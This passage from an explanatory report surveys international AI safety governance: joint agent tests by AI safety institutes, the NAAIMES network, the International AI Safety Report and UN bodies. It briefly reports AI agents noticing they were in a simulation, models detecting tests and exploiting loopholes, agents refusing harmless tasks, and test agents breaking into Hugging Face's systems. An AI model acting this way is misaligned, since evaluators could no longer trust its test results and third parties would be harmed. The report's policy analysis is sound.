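The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that plan and use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged across languages, a large closed model passed 46% of the tasks on leaks and fraud and a smaller open model passed 23%. These rates are far below those in the second exercise, but they do not show that agents are that much less safe, because an agent could fail by refusing a harmless task or using a tool incorrectly. Each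 language also had only 156 tasks, which each model attempted once. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation, so they might have behaved differently in real use.

For the cybersecurity strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on 119 hacking exercises under different settings. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), brought almost no extra successes. Making the output more random clearly hurt one model but not the other. Identical settings can therefore put one model at a disadvantage, so the institutes recommended short trials to find suitable settings for each model before the full test.

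Members did not share the work equally. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's documented role and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Neither Kenya nor Canada, a much richer country, is documented as having run a model in any of the three exercises. The documents do not show whether either country chose its role.

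### A new name and written guidance

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The membership stayed the same, but the purpose narrowed. According to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, members would now concentrate on the science of measuring and evaluating AI. It presented this as a way to build public trust and so encourage people to adopt AI.

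In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, listed in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and report how uncertain the results are. They had not settled which details evaluators should keep secret, or how to choose between tests when money and staff are short.

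They met again in Seoul in July and completed their first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It addresses both problems from the pilot. The guide says that evaluators comparing models should always score answers in the same way, but may vary the instructions to find out the most each model can do.

The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing, automatically scored tests. It does not cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI makes people better at causing harm, or how to interpret results. Governments would have to agree on how to interpret results before they could act together on a dangerous model. Members planned to work on agents next, but joint testing seems to have stopped, since Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025.

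### What the members pool

Network members share methods, translations, some test data and some findings, but they have no common budget, laboratory or model. At the network's launch in San Francisco, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, such as fake images, under a joint agenda. Each funder kept control of its own money, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. South Korea's share, for example, was for its own institute's programme. The American share, $3.8 million, was to come through the aid agency USAID, which the next administration closed in 2025.

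The Alignment Project comes closer to a shared research fund. The British institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million to pay for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Its partners included Canada's institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon also offered computing power. In February 2026 the British government said the fund stood at £27 million, with about 60 projects in eight countries.

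The project serves part of the purpose Ho and colleagues intended for their AI Safety Project. But the researchers stay in their own institutions, and the partners do not govern the fund the way CERN's members govern CERN. The whole fund is also less than half the amount the British institute was due to receive in a single year.

A loose network has advantages over a laboratory. This one was quick to set up, launching in San Francisco a year after Bletchley, and no parliament had to ratify a treaty. It was also cheap, since the pilot took about two months and mainly required staff time and computing power that the three institutes already had.

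National institutes can also use classified information that governments would be unlikely to give to an international staff. Testers may need it to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. In 2024 the American institute set up a taskforce to study such risks with the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. The institute could tell allies that a model was dangerous without explaining exactly why.

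The Network depends on what companies and member governments choose to offer. The models named in the exercise reports were ones that anyone could already download. The exercises improved the members' methods, but they did not show whether ten governments could examine an unreleased model together, as a joint safety laboratory would have needed to do.

Membership is narrow too. China is not a member, although its companies make some of the strongest open models. The third exercise covered Hindi and Telugu, but no Indian institute took part, and the AI judges were least reliable in those two languages and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues argued that every participant should have direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise. Members could do this without a treaty, but someone would have to pay for the computing power and staff that smaller institutes lack.

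National politics can also weaken the Network. The United States was its first chair but took no part in the third exercise. It did send a representative to Vancouver in July 2025, when members met and published the results, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. A government can stay in the Network while contributing very little, and no common rule requires it to contribute more.

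## Shared scientific assessment and the United Nations recommendations

Many more countries take part in reviewing existing AI research than belong to the network of AI safety institutes, which does not include China or most other countries. About thirty governments back the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at Bletchley, and since 2026 a United Nations panel has done similar work for all 193 UN members.

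### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley agreed on a narrow scope for the Report. According to the UK government's *Statement by the Chair on 2 November 2023* (2023), Yoshua Bengio's group would review existing research, identify priorities for further work and recommend no policies. These limits probably made agreement easier, since China, the United States and the European Union could support a review of the evidence without accepting any particular rules. The group also needed no laboratory or access to unreleased models, so it could publish a first version before the Seoul summit six months later.

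According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more than 30 writers draft its chapters and outside specialists check them. The writers then send a combined draft to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers in 2026. The writers use comments "where appropriate" and have full discretion over the text, so no government or company can veto a finding.

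Contributors do not have to agree with one another, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio, any other contributor or any government that supported it. Where the evidence is unclear, the report gives a range. For example, it listed a slowdown, continued progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as plausible paths for AI before 2030. Such a range reflects the uncertainty but is hard for a government to plan around, and in 2026 the report added more specific scenarios and forecasts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute.

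The interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice on the report. Ninety-six experts produced the first full report. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second full report, with more than 100 contributors, came out in February 2026. The second report concentrated on risks from the most capable models and left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first had covered.

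Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition, according to Bengio and colleagues. The countries included China but not the United States, although the US had supported the project at Bletchley and several of the writers worked at American universities.

### Comparison with the climate panel

Demis Hassabis had wanted the first international body for AI to resemble the IPCC, which reviews climate science for governments. The Safety Report also reviews existing research, but governments do not approve its text line by line, as they do the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. Line-by-line approval is slow and gives each government a chance to weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dispute the science in later negotiations. Bengio's team avoids the delay, but no government has committed itself to the team's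 findings.

Speed matters more in AI than in climate science. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year before. The new UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), cited a study that found the length of such tasks agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the figure in an annual report would be three to eight times too low by the time the next one appeared.

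Bengio and colleagues found that safety tests before release had become less reliable, because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Reviewers can warn governments about this problem, but solving it requires experiments on advanced models. The Bletchley terms exclude new research, so quicker publication would not remove this limit.

### The UN Advisory Body's seven recommendations

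António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, set up his High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, a few days before the Bletchley summit. The UN chose the body's 39 members, who came from 33 countries, from more than 2,000 nominees. They served in a personal capacity and published their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

One of the Advisory Body's main complaints was that most countries had no part in international decisions about AI. It examined seven agreements and initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118, most of them in the developing world, had joined none. The body recommended seven measures, each of which would have countries share something.

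| Recommendation | What countries would share |
|---|---|
| International scientific panel | Expert knowledge, in a yearly report and shorter studies |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | Experience of regulation, and voluntary reports of serious incidents |
| AI standards exchange | Definitions and methods for measuring AI systems |
| Capacity development network | Computing power, training data and teachers, through linked centres |
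| Global fund for AI | Money, computing power and models for countries that lack them |
| Global AI data framework | Common rules for using and exchanging training data |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | A small staff, partly on loan from existing UN agencies |

### A CERN without a central laboratory

The capacity development network was the Advisory Body's version of a CERN for AI. The Advisory Body wrote that a "distributed-CERN", linking different states and regions, could give more people access to AI tools and expertise. Its interim report of December 2023 had already drawn on CERN's example. Each region would have at least one or two centres, which could run computing clusters, train officials and researchers, and work together on topics such as using private data safely. Researchers in countries with little computing power could use machines elsewhere.

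This network would share access, but the Advisory Body stated that it should not concentrate "hardware, talent and data", which is largely what CERN does for particle physics. The plan for the global fund also mentions CERN as one of several organisations from which the fund's managers could learn how to pool resources, including the vaccine fund Gavi and companies that rent out computer time.

The Advisory Body suggested a "relatively modest fund" for training small and medium-sized models, such as one that could teach farmers in their own language, and for collecting data where companies had no commercial reason to do so. The fund would not have paid for frontier AI, because the Advisory Body thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggled to get. The plan therefore belongs with the public-benefit proposals for a CERN for AI. The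 centres could have done some safety testing, but the Advisory Body did not propose a laboratory for studying how to control the most capable models.

The Advisory Body avoided a larger institution partly for political reasons. In its consultations, it found that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, and that states had little interest in "an expensive new organization". It concentrated on what the UN could realistically do within a year and did not recommend an agency for the time being. An enforcement agency would resemble a nuclear inspectorate more than a laboratory, so only the remark about expense counts directly against a CERN for AI. The Advisory Body did not estimate the cost of a laboratory or compare its likely results with those of the network.

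### Whether AI research should be more distributed than physics

The Advisory Body also objected to copying CERN on technical grounds, because AI "requires a more distributed approach" than experimental physics. It still considered CERN a better model for AI than governments' earlier plan to pool nuclear fuel for peaceful use, which had not worked out as intended.

The report gives no reasons for this claim where it appears, but other passages suggest some. A team adapting a model for local farmers needs local data and people who speak the language, but can manage with a fairly small computer. Many large computers are also idle some of the time. Researchers elsewhere could use them if engineers can make different kinds of machine work together and urgent jobs, such as weather forecasts, still come first.

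These are good reasons to spread out the work of adapting and testing models, and the institutes' joint tests in different languages support them.

Training a frontier model is harder to spread across distant sites, because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and links between sites are slower than links inside one building. A model's weights are also easier to protect at a few sites than at many. The UN panel found that economies of scale push the training of the most powerful systems towards a few large developers. It cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%.

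The contrast with physics is also weaker than it looks. CERN's accelerators are in one place, but computing centres in dozens of countries process the data, and many physicists analyse it at their own universities. An AI laboratory could divide its work similarly, training and guarding its largest models at one site while partners elsewhere built applications and tests. The Advisory Body's claim is convincing for the small models that its fund would have supported, but it is a poor argument against a central laboratory for frontier AI or for safety research that needs a frontier model's weights.

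### A laboratory as part of a later bargain

The Advisory Body did leave open the possibility of something closer to CERN. If countries one day needed enforceable limits on AI, they might create a global body to set them, and the agreement could include "formal CERN-like commitments" to pool research and share its benefits. This was modeled on the bargain behind the IAEA, in which countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for guarantees that they will not use it for weapons. Countries that accepted limits on AI could similarly get access to a shared laboratory, as Ho and colleagues had suggested for their Frontier AI Collaborative.

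The report lists signs that could justify a stronger institution:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state
- indications that AI is becoming "superintelligent"

The Advisory Body warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear, because AI is fast and hard to understand. It suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, while states would decide whether to act.

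An incident in the summer of 2026 came close to one of these signs. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that stopping these agents did not ensure that people could control more capable ones, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release on the panel's first short study. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. The agents' origin was known, so the incident did not involve an untraceable system, but it makes the prospect of an uncontrollable one harder to dismiss. The panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy, so it could describe the danger but not recommend that states negotiate the stronger institution.

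### What states adopted

UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, on 22 September 2024. In it, they committed to creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. In a speech at the Paris summit, published as UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*, Guterres called the Compact "the first universal agreement on the governance of AI". The Advisory Body published its final report only three days before members adopted the Compact, so its influence on the negotiators must have come mainly from its interim report and its earlier meetings with governments.

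The General Assembly established both bodies by consensus in August 2025, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The panel's 40 members come from all regions, serve for three years and do not represent their governments. Two are from the United States and two from China. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

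The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that institutions for independent assessment are still at an early stage. Countries without an AI safety institute can learn from the report what others have found, but they still cannot test models themselves.

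The UN panel and the Safety Report have similar purposes, and neither recommends policy. They differ mainly in their subjects and in how governments take part.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Countries at the Bletchley summit, 2023 | UN General Assembly, 2025 |
| Authors | More than 30 writers under Bengio | The 40 panel members |
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appointed the members through the General Assembly |
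| Subject | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI across society |
| Agreement on the text | Writers have full discretion | Broad consensus, though members need not endorse every point |
| Publication | Before AI summits, with updates in between | Before UN dialogues, with short studies in between |

At least four people worked on both reports: Bengio, Balaraman Ravindran, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir. The overlap probably helped the UN panel produce a report within four months of its first meeting. It also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than agreement between two separate groups of experts would be.

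The UN panel has a stronger claim to speak for the whole world, but this could expose it to more political pressure. Tony Oweke, who used to represent 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, discussed this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, he wrote, while scientists must be free from political influence for people to believe their findings. He argued that scientific bodies lose their authority when they fail to balance the two.

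### The dialogue, the fund and the United States

The first UN dialogue on governing AI took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told the delegates that companies were deploying AI faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people who build it. GDN Online reported that governments met to discuss rules and did not intend to negotiate a treaty. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, so the meetings are less frequent than the two a year the Advisory Body wanted.

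The global fund has made less progress. In the Compact, states asked Guterres only to suggest voluntary ways of paying for AI skills and equipment in poorer countries. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, he announced that the scientific panel had its members, UN India reported, but he had only a $3 billion target for the fund. The target is roughly a tenth of what Petropoulos and colleagues thought a European laboratory would cost in its first three years.

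American policy had turned against a UN role. The United States did not block the resolution of August 2025, but a month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected international bodies' efforts to control AI centrally. In February 2026 the United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members. President Trump preferred to deal with the companies directly. In September 2026 he brought together leading executives, who signed an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). American scientists can still serve on the panel, but without American support the UN would find it very hard to set up a shared laboratory for frontier AI, since most of the necessary computing power is in the United States.

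At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres nevertheless called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start with common safety measures, a system for testing models and basic requirements for oversight, as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, so that they could learn from one another.

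These proposals go further than the dialogue in Geneva, but they concern the supervision of AI that companies develop. Other participants at the summit suggested that governments, businesses and charities set up regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. This is close to what the Advisory Body had wanted its network and fund to provide two years earlier. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.
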